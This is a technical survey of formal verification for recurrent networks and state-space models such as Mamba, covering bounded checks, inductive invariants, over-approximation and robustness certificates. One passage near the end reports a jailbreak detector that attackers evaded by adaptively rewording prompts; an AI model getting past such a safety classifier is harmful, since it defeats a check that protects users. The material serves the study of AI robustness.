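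Values that satisfy the formula describe a run from the starting state to a violation, so the method raises no false alarms as long as the formula matches the deployed model exactly. If no values satisfy it, the model is safe for k steps but could still fail at step k + 1. Users often raise k one step at a time, in which case the first violation they find is a shortest one.

The small model with three fractional bits and ties rounded to even first reaches its limit of 2 at step 5. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable for k = 4, and for k = 5 the solver returns the input 1, 1, 1, 1, 1. The result for k = 4 proves only that the model is safe for the first four steps.

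Bounded checks of ordinary software often use very small bounds. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,005 bounded checks from 24 open-source C and Rust projects. Of these, 54% set an explicit limit on how often loops repeat, and the largest limit in each such check had a median of two. The tools also test whether a loop could have continued past its limit, and this test failed in only two of the 1,948 checks that finished. The main loop of a sequence model reads one token per round and stops only when the text ends, so the same test would fail for every k unless the length of the text is limited.

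### Completeness thresholds

A completeness threshold is a number of steps such that if no violation occurs within that many steps, none ever occurs. If the program around a model rejects inputs longer than n tokens, n is a threshold. Without a length limit, a model that uses fixed-width arithmetic still has a threshold, because it has finitely many states and a shortest run to a violation never visits a state twice.

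How large the threshold looks depends on how one computes it. For the small model with six-bit numbers, three of the bits fractional, the methods give:

| Method | Steps |
|---|---|
| List all reachable states and count the steps to the farthest one | 5 |
| Find the longest run that never repeats a state | 12 |
| Count the states that the number format allows | 64 |
| Use the general bound 2^(2Ldb) from Alsmann and Lange | 4,096 |

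Five steps are enough, but showing this requires listing all reachable states, which already answers the safety question. A solver can find the bound of 12 without such a list. One drops the violation from the formula, requires all states to differ, and raises k until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. Here the solver finds a run of 12 steps through 13 different states, but no such run of 13 steps. If the limit were 2.125 instead of 2, a bounded check with k = 12 would therefore prove the model safe at every length.

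The general bound is useless for anything much larger. For the Mamba with 4,096 state values of 16 bits each, the bound has more than 39,000 digits, and the formula needs a copy of the model for every step. The true threshold may be far smaller, but for the gated models that count in binary, it is exponential in the size of the model.

A solver can run out of time even when the threshold is small and known. *Kani* (Delmas, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounded model checker for Rust programs and its use on Euclid's algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 64-bit inputs, the algorithm's loop runs at most 93 times, so a limit of 94 covers every case, but the solver still had no answer after an hour.

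### Inductive invariants

Induction can prove a property for every length by checking a single step. An inductive invariant is a set I of states that meets three conditions:

- The starting state lies in I.
- No allowed input takes a state in I to a state outside I.
- I contains no violating state.

The model starts in I and can never leave it, so it never reaches a violation. A solver can check each condition with a formula that contains at most one copy of the model's step, so the formula's size does not depend on the input length.

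For the small model over the real numbers, the interval [0, 2) is an inductive invariant. It contains the starting state 0. If 0 ≤ h < 2, then 0 ≤ 0.5·h < 1, and adding an input of 0 or 1 gives a number in [0, 2). No state in the interval reaches the limit. Unlike the geometric series argument in the first section, this proof needs no formula for h_t.

An interval from 0 up to c is inductive only if 0.5·c + 1 ≤ c, so c must be at least 2, and the limit does not allow a larger c. With three fractional bits, the interval with c = 2 fails because h = 1.875 and x = 1 lead to 2 after rounding. Like a bounded check, a proof by invariant therefore has to use the deployed model's arithmetic.

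Every safe model has an inductive invariant, because the set of states it can reach is one. The difficulty is to describe an invariant in a formula that a solver can check. When precision may grow with the input, some safe models have no such formula, because it would amount to a proof of safety and no such proof exists for those models.

### Assuming more than one step

A true property often fails the one-step check. Suppose the small model has a second coordinate that stores the previous state, g_t = h_(t−1), and the property is that g stays below 2. The solver can start from g = 0 and h = 5, which satisfies the property, and one step later g is 5. The model never reaches h = 5, but the formula doesn't exclude it.

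One remedy is to strengthen the candidate by adding h < 2. Another is k-induction, which assumes the property P for k consecutive states instead of one:

P(s_0) and Step(s_0, s_1) and P(s_1) and … and Step(s_(k−1), s_k) and not P(s_k)

If this formula is unsatisfiable and a bounded check finds no violation in the first k states of a real run, the property holds at every length. In the example, k = 2 is enough. Since g copies h from the previous state, if g is below 2 in the second state, then h was below 2 in the first. One step of the small model keeps h below 2, so h is below 2 in the second state and g is below 2 in the third.

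For some models k-induction fails for every k, because the solver can cycle through safe but unreachable states any number of times before it steps to a violation. Requiring all the states to differ removes these loops. With fixed-width arithmetic the method then always reaches an answer, although k may have to grow to about the length of the longest run without a repeated state. Dantas and colleagues describe how ESBMC combines bounded checks, which find violations, with k-induction, which proves that none exist.

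Delmas and colleagues also used an invariant for Euclid's algorithm. It states that the two current numbers always have the same common divisors as the two inputs. With this invariant, the solver finished in 0.54 seconds instead of running for more than an hour, but it proved only that the result is positive. The invariant also implies that the result divides both inputs, which the solver could not deduce by itself.

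### Unrolled agents

The earliest of the main experiments on recurrent networks used bounded checks. In *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019) trained a ReLU network with 16 hidden units to keep a simulated pendulum upright by pushing it left or right. They checked whether a pendulum that starts at or slightly to the right of vertical, and may already be moving further right, can be more than a given angle to the left after n steps. A second ReLU network approximated the pendulum's equations of motion, so the answers apply to this approximation.

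Akintunde and colleagues unrolled the network in two ways and gave the resulting formulas to a mixed-integer solver. The first version multiplies all the inputs by the weights at the start and carries the results, 16 numbers per input, to the step that needs them. The second carries the original inputs, which have two numbers each. At eight steps, the first version had 11,130 variables and took between 240 and 693 seconds, depending on the angle. The second had 4,970 variables and took less than a second, although it took 32 seconds on one seven-step question.

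In one violation, the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the network pushes it left three times in a row instead of correcting the fall.

These formulas grow faster than the number of steps. The network's action at step t depends on all its observations so far, and the encoding adds a new unrolling of length t for each t. Eight steps therefore need 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent step. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids the repetition by defining the hidden states at step t from those at step t − 1.

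Hosseini and colleagues later compared both encodings with their own, which adds quick bounds on each unit and uses them to remove cases before the solver starts. The test was a simulated moon lander controlled by a network with two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the property was that the lander's tilt is below a given angle after t steps. The ranges cover three different angles:

| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
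|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | 0.1 s or less |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 10 | more than 10,000 s | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

The paper reports a roughly tenfold speed-up over the recursive encoding for larger numbers of steps, but its figures show a speed-up of about fourfold at ten steps. The fastest method takes about 8 to 11 times as long for ten steps as for five. If that growth continued, 100 steps would take longer than the age of the universe.

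### Invariants with a fixed shape

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid unrolling altogether. They cut the network's loop by turning every stored value into an ordinary input, and they add one more input t for the time. The result is a feed-forward network of almost the same size, which the solver Marabou can handle. An invariant then limits each stored value m_t by two straight lines:

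a·(t − 1) ≤ m_t ≤ b·(t − 1)

Marabou checks whether the bounds still hold after one step, and then whether any stored value within them leads to a violation. If the bounds do not hold after the step, the program loosens them. If they hold but allow a violation, the program tightens them.

In one example, a single unit computes ReLU(m_t + x_t) and stores the result as m_{t+1} for the next step. Each input x_t lies between −3 and 3, and the question is whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. The inductive invariant is that m_t is at most 3(t − 1). If this holds at step t, the output is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so the invariant also holds at step t + 1. The output is therefore at most 15 after five steps and cannot reach 16.

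Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on six speaker-recognition networks with about 220 units each, most of them in layers without memory. They took 25 random input vectors and used each one as the input at every time step. For each sequence length from 2 to 20 steps, they asked whether changing each input number by up to 0.01 could raise the runner-up speaker's score to the winner's. The method proved that this was impossible in 1,919 of the 2,850 cases (67%) and did not settle the rest. The median time was 5.4 seconds, and the longest run took 5,701 seconds.

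The number of proofs, out of 25 for each entry, depended strongly on how many units had memory:

| Recurrent layers | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 units, then 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 units | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 units, then 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 units, then 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 units | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

On another, smaller network, the tool could handle long sequences. It answered a question about 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had no answer after 24 hours. But with eight units in one recurrent layer, the method failed in 23 of 25 cases from four steps onwards. The proofs also do not establish full robustness, because they do not rule out that a third speaker overtakes the winner.

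Jacoby and colleagues attribute many of the failures to the linear invariants, whose bounds keep rising while the values in the network typically do not. In the small model, the first input can take the state to 1, so b must be at least 1, and the invariant then allows a stored value of 2 at step 3. The new state can then be 0.5·2 + 1 = 2, which violates the safety property. A linear invariant proves the small model safe for only two steps, while the constant bound [0, 2) proves it safe for every length.

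### Growing and shrinking a set

Hosseini and colleagues also verify properties that must hold forever, without fixing the shape of the invariant in advance. One of their searches starts from the initial states and keeps adding the states reachable in one more step, until nothing new appears. The other starts from all states and repeatedly applies the model's step to the whole set, which shrinks. This search succeeds when no violating state remains in the set, provided that the model is also safe during the steps taken to reach that point.

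Suppose the second search starts from all states between −4 and 4 in the small model over the reals. The upper end of the set falls from 4 to 3, 2.5, 2.25 and 2.125, so for a limit of 2.2 the search succeeds after four rounds. For a limit of 2 it never succeeds, because the upper end stays above 2. The first search never finishes either, because every step adds new fractions. Both would reach their step limit and return "unknown", even though the interval [0, 2) gives a short proof. With three fractional bits, the first search finds the violation after five steps and stops.

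Hosseini and colleagues tried this on networks that balance a pole on a cart, checking that the pole's angle stays below a limit and the cart stays near the centre forever. They searched up to nine steps deep with a timeout of 10,000 seconds. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units, proofs took between 5 and 12 seconds. The tool found in under three seconds that a network with one layer of 16 units violated the property. For one layer of 32 units, it proved the tightest of four angle limits in 41 seconds. That proof also implies the three looser limits, but two of the runs for those limits timed out and the third took more than two hours.

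To refute a claim that something eventually happens, Hosseini and colleagues search for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state before the event has happened and can therefore repeat forever. As printed, their algorithm reports a lasso whenever some state is possible both after t steps and after fewer steps, but the formula also has to require that a single run visits that state both times. For example, a counter that starts at either 0 or 1 and goes up by 1 at each step can be at 1 immediately, if it starts there, or after one step, if it starts at 0. No run returns to 1, and every run reaches 10. Unless the program adds the single-run requirement, it can wrongly report that the event may never happen.

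The experiments covered only small ReLU networks. Hosseini and colleagues write that their framework also applies to state-space models such as Mamba, but they did not test any.

### Why large states make invariants hard to find

The bounds on different coordinates depend on each other. Jacoby and colleagues discuss a layer in which one unit computes ReLU(m1 + m2 − x), where m1 and m2 are the layer's two stored values and x lies between −3 and 3. If m2 is always 0, the bound m1 ≤ 8(t − 1) still holds after each step, because 8(t − 1) + 3 is less than 8t. Suppose instead that m2 can only be bounded by 3(t − 1). The first unit's new value can then be as large as 11(t − 1) + 3, which exceeds 8t from step 3 onwards, so the first bound has to change too. That change may in turn invalidate the second bound. A layer with thousands of coordinates has thousands of bounds to adjust together.

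An invariant may also need more than separate bounds on each coordinate. If two coordinates are always equal, it may need to state that, and 4,096 coordinates form more than eight million pairs. In Mamba-3, the gate rotates pairs of coordinates. Rotating a square by 45 degrees moves its corners outside the original square, so bounds on each coordinate still hold after such a step only if the gate also scales the pair by about 0.71 or less. Rotating a disc about its centre leaves it unchanged, but its formula contains squared terms, which are harder for a solver than linear bounds.

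Complexity theory suggests that no choice of shape will always work. If every safe gated SSM with six-bit numbers had an invariant with a polynomial-size description, one could decide safety by guessing the invariant and checking that no single step leaves it. This would put a PSPACE-complete problem into a class just above NP, and few researchers believe that this class equals PSPACE.

Programmers rarely write invariants even for ordinary loops. Kolyakov and colleagues found invariants in only three of their 24 projects. Programmers at least know what their loops are for, whereas the numbers in a trained hidden state come without an explanation. But a solver checks every candidate invariant, so candidates can come from any source and a wrong one does no harm. Dantas and colleagues report that language models now propose loop invariants for ordinary programs.

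### When the search fails

A failed search for an inductive invariant does not show that a model is unsafe. If a step can leave the candidate, the solver returns a state in the candidate and an input that leads out of it. For the real-valued small model and the candidate [0, 1.9], it may return h = 1.9 and x = 1, which lead to 1.95. The candidate is too small, but the model is still safe for a limit of 2.

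A candidate invariant can also be too large. Every step of the small model keeps states in the interval [0, 3] inside it, but the interval contains states above the limit that the model never reaches. Only a run from the starting state proves a violation, so if the search for an invariant fails, the next step is a bounded check. If that finds no violation, the question stays open, as it did in the 931 cases that Jacoby and colleagues could not settle. Those networks may be vulnerable, or a better invariant might prove them safe.

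For layers with several stored values, the method uses a mixed-integer solver to search for suitable straight lines. The solver can also prove that no valid lines exist, but the network may still be safe because the proof covers only straight lines.

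## Over-approximation: sound methods that may not reach an answer

An over-approximation replaces the states a model can reach with a larger set that is simpler to describe. If the larger set contains no violating state, the model is safe. If it contains one, the model may still never reach that state, so the verifier has to answer "unknown". The method gives up completeness for speed. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) notes that computing the exact range of a network's outputs often takes exponential time, while an over-approximation often takes only polynomial time.

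### Intervals

The simplest method, interval propagation, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state. In the small model h_t = 0.5·h_(t-1) + x_t, where each input is 0 or 1, if the old state is between l and u, the new state is between 0.5·l and 0.5·u + 1. Starting from exactly 0, the intervals are [0, 1], [0, 1.5], [0, 1.75] and so on. The upper limit after t steps is 2 − 2^(1−t), which is also the largest state the model can reach in t steps. Interval propagation therefore proves that the state stays below 2 for any fixed sequence length.

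A proof for every length needs one interval that contains all of these. The smallest closed one is [0, 2], and another step maps it to itself, because 0.5·2 + 1 = 2. But it contains the violating state 2, so the verifier returns "unknown" even though the model is safe. The half-open interval [0, 2) from the previous section would prove the model safe, but a program that stores only two end points cannot distinguish it from [0, 2]. If the limit were 2.1 instead of 2, the closed interval would be enough for a proof.

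The version of the model with three fractional bits and ties rounded to even does reach 2. Its interval is also [0, 2], so the verifier gives the same answer for the safe model and the unsafe one.

### Linear bounds and star sets

Intervals also lose the connections between numbers. Take a ReLU network with inputs between 0 and 1 and the update

h_t = ReLU(x_t − h_(t-1)), with h_0 = 0

The network also stores the previous state and outputs h_t + h_(t-1). After two steps, h_1 is x_1 and h_2 is ReLU(x_2 − x_1), so the output is the larger of x_1 and x_2. The output never exceeds 1. Suppose a verifier must prove that the output stays below 1.2.

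With intervals, h_1 lies between 0 and 1, x_2 − h_1 lies between −1 and 1, and h_2 lies between 0 and 1. Adding the upper limits of h_1 and h_2 gives 2, so the answer is "unknown". h_2 can only be 1 if h_1 is 0, but separate limits for h_1 and h_2 cannot express this.

Linear-bound propagation instead limits each unit by straight lines in earlier quantities. If the input b of a ReLU unit lies between L and U, with L below 0 and U above 0, then

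ReLU(b) ≤ U·(b − L)/(U − L)

The right-hand side is the line that joins the two ends of the curve. (For lower limits, one can use 0 or b.) Here L is −1 and U is 1, so h_2 is at most (x_2 − h_1 + 1)/2. The method puts this line into the output and replaces h_1 by x_1 before inserting any numbers:

h_2 + h_1 ≤ (x_2 − x_1 + 1)/2 + x_1 = (x_1 + x_2 + 1)/2 ≤ 1.5

Part of x_1 cancels, which makes the bound tighter than 2. It would prove a limit of 1.6, but not 1.2.

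A star set describes the states as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, with linear constraints on the weights. In this example, the weights can be the inputs x_1 and x_2. When a ReLU unit can be either active or inactive, the exact form of the method splits the star in two. One star has the constraint x_2 ≥ x_1 and the states h_1 = x_1, h_2 = x_2 − x_1, so the output is x_2. The other has x_2 ≤ x_1 and h_2 = 0, so the output is x_1. Solving a linear program for each star gives a maximum output of 1, which proves the property.

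This precision takes a lot of computation, because every undecided unit can double the number of stars at every step. With 32 undecided units at each of ten steps, there could be 2^320 stars. A version that needs less computation keeps a single star and adds the straight-line limits on each ReLU unit as constraints. In the example, it gives 1.5 again.

Tran, Choi and colleagues applied star sets to recurrent networks in 2023, propagating them through the network step by step. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses hybrid zonotopes, which include variables that take only two values, so a single set can represent both cases of a ReLU unit. Humphries and Midgley point out that such propagation certifies one sequence length at a time.

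### Products of two uncertain quantities

A ReLU unit has one input, so a flat line can bound it. A gate multiplies the state by a number that itself depends on the input, and the verifier has only ranges for both. Suppose the gate G lies between G_L and G_U and the state h between h_L and h_U. Then (G − G_L)·(h_U − h) cannot be negative, because neither factor is. Multiplying it out gives

G·h ≤ h_U·G + G_L·h − G_L·h_U

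The right-hand side is a plane above the curved surface G·h. The other corners of the ranges give a second upper plane and two lower ones in the same way. At the centre of the ranges, each plane differs from G·h by a quarter of the product of the two ranges' widths. For a gate between 0 and 1 and a state between −1 and 1, the true product at the centre is 0, and the planes allow any value from −0.5 to 0.5. A wide state range therefore makes the next error larger, which widens the range again.

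A verifier could keep both upper planes and use the lower one at each point, but the result would no longer be linear, and the number of combinations would grow exponentially from layer to layer. For the products in a transformer's attention layers, Liu and colleagues write the minimum of the planes p and q as p − ReLU(p − q) and use the established line bounds for ReLU.

In the Mamba update from the section on SMT solvers, the gate appears twice:

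h_t = G_t·h_(t-1) + (1 − G_t)·c_t, with c_t = B_t·u_t/λ

The new state is a weighted average of the old state and c_t, the value where the state would settle if the same input repeated forever. If the state starts between −M and M and every c_t lies in that range, the state stays in that range whatever the gates are. In the small model, c_t is 0 or 2, so the state always lies in [0, 2].

Ordinary interval arithmetic treats G_t and 1 − G_t as unrelated. Suppose the gate lies between 0.1 and 0.9, M is 1, and the state starts at no more than 1. The computed upper bound rises to 0.9·1 + 0.9·1 = 1.8 after one step and 2.52 after two, and eventually settles at 9, although the true limit is 1. Humphries and Midgley found that this made the interval about 95 times too wide on one of their trained models. Treating the average as a single operation removes the excess width.

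### Verifiers for recurrent networks

Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, were the first to compute guaranteed robustness bounds for LSTMs. Their tool uses linear bounds, with planes for the gate products. They cut images of handwritten digits into 4, 7 or 14 pieces, called frames, and trained networks that read one frame per step. For each image, the tool computes a radius within which no change to the pixels can alter the answer. Ko and colleagues also ran an attack that searches for a small change that does alter it. The averages for LSTMs with 32 hidden units are:

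| Frames | Certified radius | Change found by the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

The true radius lies between the two columns. The attack did not get easier as the number of frames grew, so the shrinking certified radius probably reflects looser bounds rather than more fragile networks. An error in the bounds for an early step carries into every later step.

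*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen et al., 2020) presents PROVER, a tool that computes tighter planes. To bound a gate product from below, PROVER samples 100 points in the ranges of the two inputs and solves a linear program for the plane that lies under the surface at all of them and is as close to it as possible on average. The plane may still rise above the surface between the samples, so PROVER computes the largest overshoot exactly, by checking the corners, the edges and the points where the derivatives are zero, and lowers the plane by that amount.

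The tightest plane for each unit does not always give the best final bound. Ryou and colleagues work through an example with one LSTM cell and two classes, where the property to prove is that the correct class always scores higher than the other. With the tightest planes, the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the other's is −0.11, so the answer would be "unknown". PROVER therefore computes five planes for each product and uses gradient descent to find a mixture that improves the final bound. The mixture raises the bound to 0.01, which proves the property.

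PROVER is also faster than the tool of Ko and colleagues. To certify changes to the first of seven frames, it took 65 seconds per image with single planes and 348 seconds with mixtures, while the older tool took 2,160. But its precision also falls with length. With changes of up to 0.01 to every pixel, it certified the following shares of the correctly classified digits:

| Frames | Units per layer | Layers | Certified with mixtures | Certified with single planes |
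|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 91% | 89% |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 95% | 65% |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 63% | 56% |

Quadrupling the number of units did no harm, while three extra steps cost 28 percentage points.

Ryou and colleagues also certified speech classifiers. On recordings of spoken digits, which averaged 14.7 frames, the version with single planes certified 86% when each sound sample could change by at most −90 decibels relative to the loudest one, and 70% at −80 decibels. These figures dropped to 61% and 20% when they used intervals instead of linear bounds for the sound processing before the network. On a classifier that distinguishes 35 words, the version with mixtures certified 75% at −110 decibels and 46% at −100.

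A perturbation at −100 decibels moves each sample by at most a hundred-thousandth of the loudest sample's value, while a 16-bit recording at full volume stores samples in steps of about one part in 32,000. The certificates for the 35-word classifier therefore cover changes smaller than the rounding in an ordinary sound file.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the error at each step. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) encloses the surface of a gate product in a truncated prism, and its tool DeepPrism improves on earlier verifiers for images and speech. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, split a unit's range at zero where the relaxation causes the largest error. On each side of zero, a ReLU unit is exactly linear, and the lines around a tanh curve lie much closer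 to it. Splitting at every step would produce too many cases, so they estimate how much the hidden state at each step contributes to the final bound and split only at the steps that contribute most. This method proved more cases than over-approximation alone but took longer to run.

Other methods bound sensitivity, meaning how much the output can change per unit change of the input. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) does this for recurrent networks, partly because methods that propagate sets mostly need ReLU or other piecewise-linear functions. Sensitivity bounds are also the main approach for Mamba, whose gates contain exponentials.

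### A sensitivity bound for Mamba at every length

A perturbation of Mamba's input changes both the value that enters the state and, through the timescale Δ_t, the gate G_t = e^(−λΔ_t). Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) prove in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* that the recurrence is stable when the timescale is held at its original value. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) let the timescale vary in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*. They prove that bounded inputs keep the state bounded, and their upper bound on the effect of a perturbation grows in proportion to sequence length.

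The growth comes from measuring the change in the timescale as a difference. If Δ_t changes by a given amount, the gate changes by at most λ times that amount. This bound is the same at every step, so the errors can keep adding up unless the timescale has a positive lower limit (a floor), which makes each step shrink the old error by at least a fixed factor.

Humphries and Midgley measure the change as a ratio. They compare an original run with a perturbed one, marked by a prime, under these assumptions:

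- Both runs start from the same state, between −M and M.
- At every step, the timescales Δ_t and Δ'_t differ by at most a factor e^ρ.
- At every step, c_t and c'_t differ by at most η, and c'_t lies between −M and M.

They prove that the states then satisfy, at every length,

|h_t − h'_t| ≤ η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

The key lemma is that the gate can change by only a fixed fraction of the weight on the new input:

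|G_t − G'_t| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)·(1 − G_t)

To prove this, write x for λΔ_t and f(x) for the weight 1 − G_t = 1 − e^(−x). Since f rises from 0 and flattens, f(x)/x falls as x grows. Suppose the perturbation changes x to rx, where r is between e^(−ρ) and e^ρ. Then f(rx) lies between f(x) and r·f(x), so the weight changes by at most |r − 1|·f(x). This is at most (e^ρ − 1)·f(x), because 1 − e^(−ρ) is no larger than e^ρ − 1. The gate changes by the same amount as the weight, in the opposite direction.

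For the theorem, let e_t be h_t − h'_t. Subtracting the two updates and rearranging gives

e_t = G_t·e_(t-1) + (1 − G_t)·(c_t − c'_t) + (G_t − G'_t)·(h'_(t-1) − c'_t)

The difference c_t − c'_t is at most η in size. Since h'_(t-1) and c'_t both lie between −M and M, they differ by at most 2M, and the lemma bounds the factor in front of them. Together,

|e_t| ≤ G_t·|e_(t-1)| + (1 − G_t)·(η + 2M(e^ρ − 1))

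The right-hand side is a weighted average of the old gap and a constant, and the gap starts at 0, so it never exceeds the constant. When the gate is close to 1, old errors fade slowly, but each step adds correspondingly little new error.

With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, the gap stays below 0.211 at every length. Humphries and Midgley construct runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to η + 2M·tanh(ρ/2), which is 0.0999 here. For small perturbations, the bound is therefore at most about twice the best possible one. A numerical search found no gaps larger than these.

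The released Mamba code adds Δ_t·B_t·u_t to the state instead of (1 − G_t)·c_t. A similar bound holds for this version, with larger constants, if the timescale has an upper limit. The theorem does not cover Mamba-3 because its gate rotates pairs of coordinates and is therefore not a number between 0 and 1.

### From one state value to a whole block

To get a guarantee for every input, Humphries and Midgley need a value of M that no input can exceed. They start from the layer normalisation at the start of each Mamba block, which, before the trained scaling, keeps every coordinate of a vector of 64 numbers to at most √63, or about 7.9. Interval arithmetic carries such limits through the rest of the block.

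Their two stock-market models have two blocks each. One keeps the timescale between 0.001 and 0.1, and the other uses Mamba's softplus function, which can come arbitrarily close to 0. For each block, they compared their certificate with one that measures the change in the timescale as a difference, in a slightly sharper form than that of Cao and colleagues:

| | Timescale from 0.001 to 0.1 | Softplus timescale |
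|---|---|---|
| Lengths at which the difference-based certificate is tighter | Up to about 8 steps | None |
| How many times looser it is at 5,000 steps, without a floor | About 540 | About 20,000 |
| How many times looser it is at unlimited length, with the floor that the model guarantees | 22 to 23 | More than 10^15 |

For softplus, the guaranteed floor is as small as 10^(−21), too small to help at any realistic length.

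The new certificate holds for every sequence length, but it is extremely loose. Humphries and Midgley ran gradient attacks, which search for the perturbation with the largest effect, on sequences of 10 to 5,000 steps. The certificate's bound was 300,000 to 3 million times the largest effect they found. For one block, it allows the output to change by about 9 when the normalised input changes by one millionth.

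The looseness builds up across the stages of the block. For the first block of the model with the restricted timescale, the table compares the certified change after each stage with the largest change that random perturbations produced there. Random perturbations miss the worst case, so the ratios of certified to observed change overstate the looseness, but they show where it arises.

| Stage | Certified change divided by observed change |
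|---|---|
| Input u_t to the state update | 8.2 |
| B_t | 134 |
| c_t | 537 |
| State h_t | 15,400 |
| Output read from the state | 324,000 |
| Output of the block | 46,500,000 |

The state update, where the theorem applies, contributes a factor of about 29. The last stage, which multiplies the result by another gate and mixes the channels, contributes a factor of about 140. The certificate uses the worst case at every stage, although there may be no single input that produces them all at once.

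The bounds are much tighter when they only have to hold near one particular input. Humphries and Midgley traced the perturbation through the block using the values that occurred at that input, and for changes of up to 0.0001 the resulting bound was at most 12.7 times what the attacks found. The timescale is known near that input, so it hardly matters whether its change is measured as a ratio or a difference.

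All these guarantees also assume exact arithmetic. For a perturbation of one millionth, Humphries and Midgley estimate that 32-bit rounding errors could exceed the certified change for 49% of the state values in one block of the restricted model and 61% in the other. In 16-bit arithmetic, the slowest gates can round to exactly 1, and the update is then no longer a weighted average.

### Contraction in a linear model

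Time-invariant models avoid uncertain gates altogether, because the matrix A in the update h_t = A·h_(t-1) + B·u_t is fixed. Thapliyal's *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* uses this to certify a small classifier that flags toxic comments. The guarantee covers every input in which each coordinate of each word's vector moves by at most δ. Let ‖A‖ be the largest row sum of absolute values in A, let ‖B‖ be the same for B, and let r_t be half the width of the widest interval in the state. Then

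r_t ≤ ‖A‖·r_(t-1) + δ·‖B‖

If ‖A‖ is below 1, r_t never exceeds δ·‖B‖/(1 − ‖A‖), however long the text is. In the small model, ‖A‖ is 0.5 and ‖B‖ is 1, so the state moves by at most 2δ.

Thapliyal trained a classifier with a penalty that pushes ‖A‖ below 1. Its ‖A‖ was 0.999, compared with 1.091 without the penalty. After 64 words, the inequality bounds the state's change at about 62·δ·‖B‖ with the penalty and about 2,900·δ·‖B‖ without it. The penalty raised the share of correctly classified comments with a certificate from 41% to 59% at δ = 0.0001, and from 0.3% to 26% at δ = 0.001. Many comments remained uncertified because their scores were close to the threshold. The average score of correctly flagged comments was 0.14, and at δ = 0.001 the score could move by 0.11 to 0.18 for most comments.

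The condition ‖A‖ < 1 is sufficient but not necessary, although the paper describes it as the exact boundary between models one can and cannot certify. If A has the rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), ‖A‖ is 2, but every input disappears from the state after two steps, so the intervals stay bounded. Intervals can also grow without limit when the states do not. This happens with the 45-degree rotation from the previous section if A also shrinks the pair by a factor of 0.8, because ‖A‖ is then about 1.13. Linear bounds traced back to the inputs are exact for a linear model, so they would certify this one.

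### A ball around an embedding is not a set of texts

Most of these certificates cover a ball, meaning all vectors within some distance of the original input. This suits images and sound, where changing the numbers slightly gives another possible input. With text, a small ball around one word's vector usually contains no other word. Ko and colleagues certified a question classifier this way and found that the words with the smallest certified radius tended to be the informative ones, such as "name" and "mountain". Such a radius shows which words the classifier is sensitive to, but the ball may not contain any word that could replace the original.

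Thapliyal compared the radii of the toxic-comment certificates with distances between word embeddings. A radius of 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and a misspelling of it. The closest synonyms are about 0.001 apart and typical ones closer to 0.005, but even with the penalty, only 13% of comments had a certificate at a radius of 0.002. A larger jailbreak detector in the same paper was trained with the same kind of penalty, but the certificates did not cover it. The detector still failed against attackers who adapted the wording of their prompts, and a ball around an embedding would not have covered such rewordings.

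A verifier can cover actual texts by starting from a list of allowed edits. If each of ten words has five permitted replacements, there are 6^10, or about 60 million, possible texts. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes Abstractive Recursive Certification, a method for LSTMs that certifies such a set of strings. Strings with the same beginning produce the same hidden state at the end of that shared part, so the method stores the state and reuses it. The certificate covers every text that the listed edits can produce, but no other rewording.

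## Testing, surrogate models and statistical estimates

A sound verifier often returns "unknown" or runs out of time on a trained model. Methods that need less computation, which only run the model or study a simpler substitute, nearly always return an answer. The violations they report are easy to confirm, but a "safe" result can be wrong, and its reliability depends on the method.

### Searching for violations

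An adversarial search uses optimisation to look for a violating input. It measures how close the model is to a violation, for example by how far the forbidden token's score is below the highest score, and changes the input step by step to reduce that gap. With numerical inputs, it can follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change helps most. Text can change only in whole tokens, so search programs use the gradient to guess which replacement token would help, then run the model on the changed text.

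Such a search can expose failures that a test set misses. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained recurrent networks on short strings of 0s and 1s from simple languages. In one of these languages, an even number of 0s always follows an odd number of consecutive 1s. An Elman network learned this language's short strings almost perfectly. They then took strings of length 200 that the network rightly accepted, and for each one tried every string in the language that differed from it by one added, removed or changed symbol. For about 96% of the original strings, the network wrongly rejected at least one of these neighbours.

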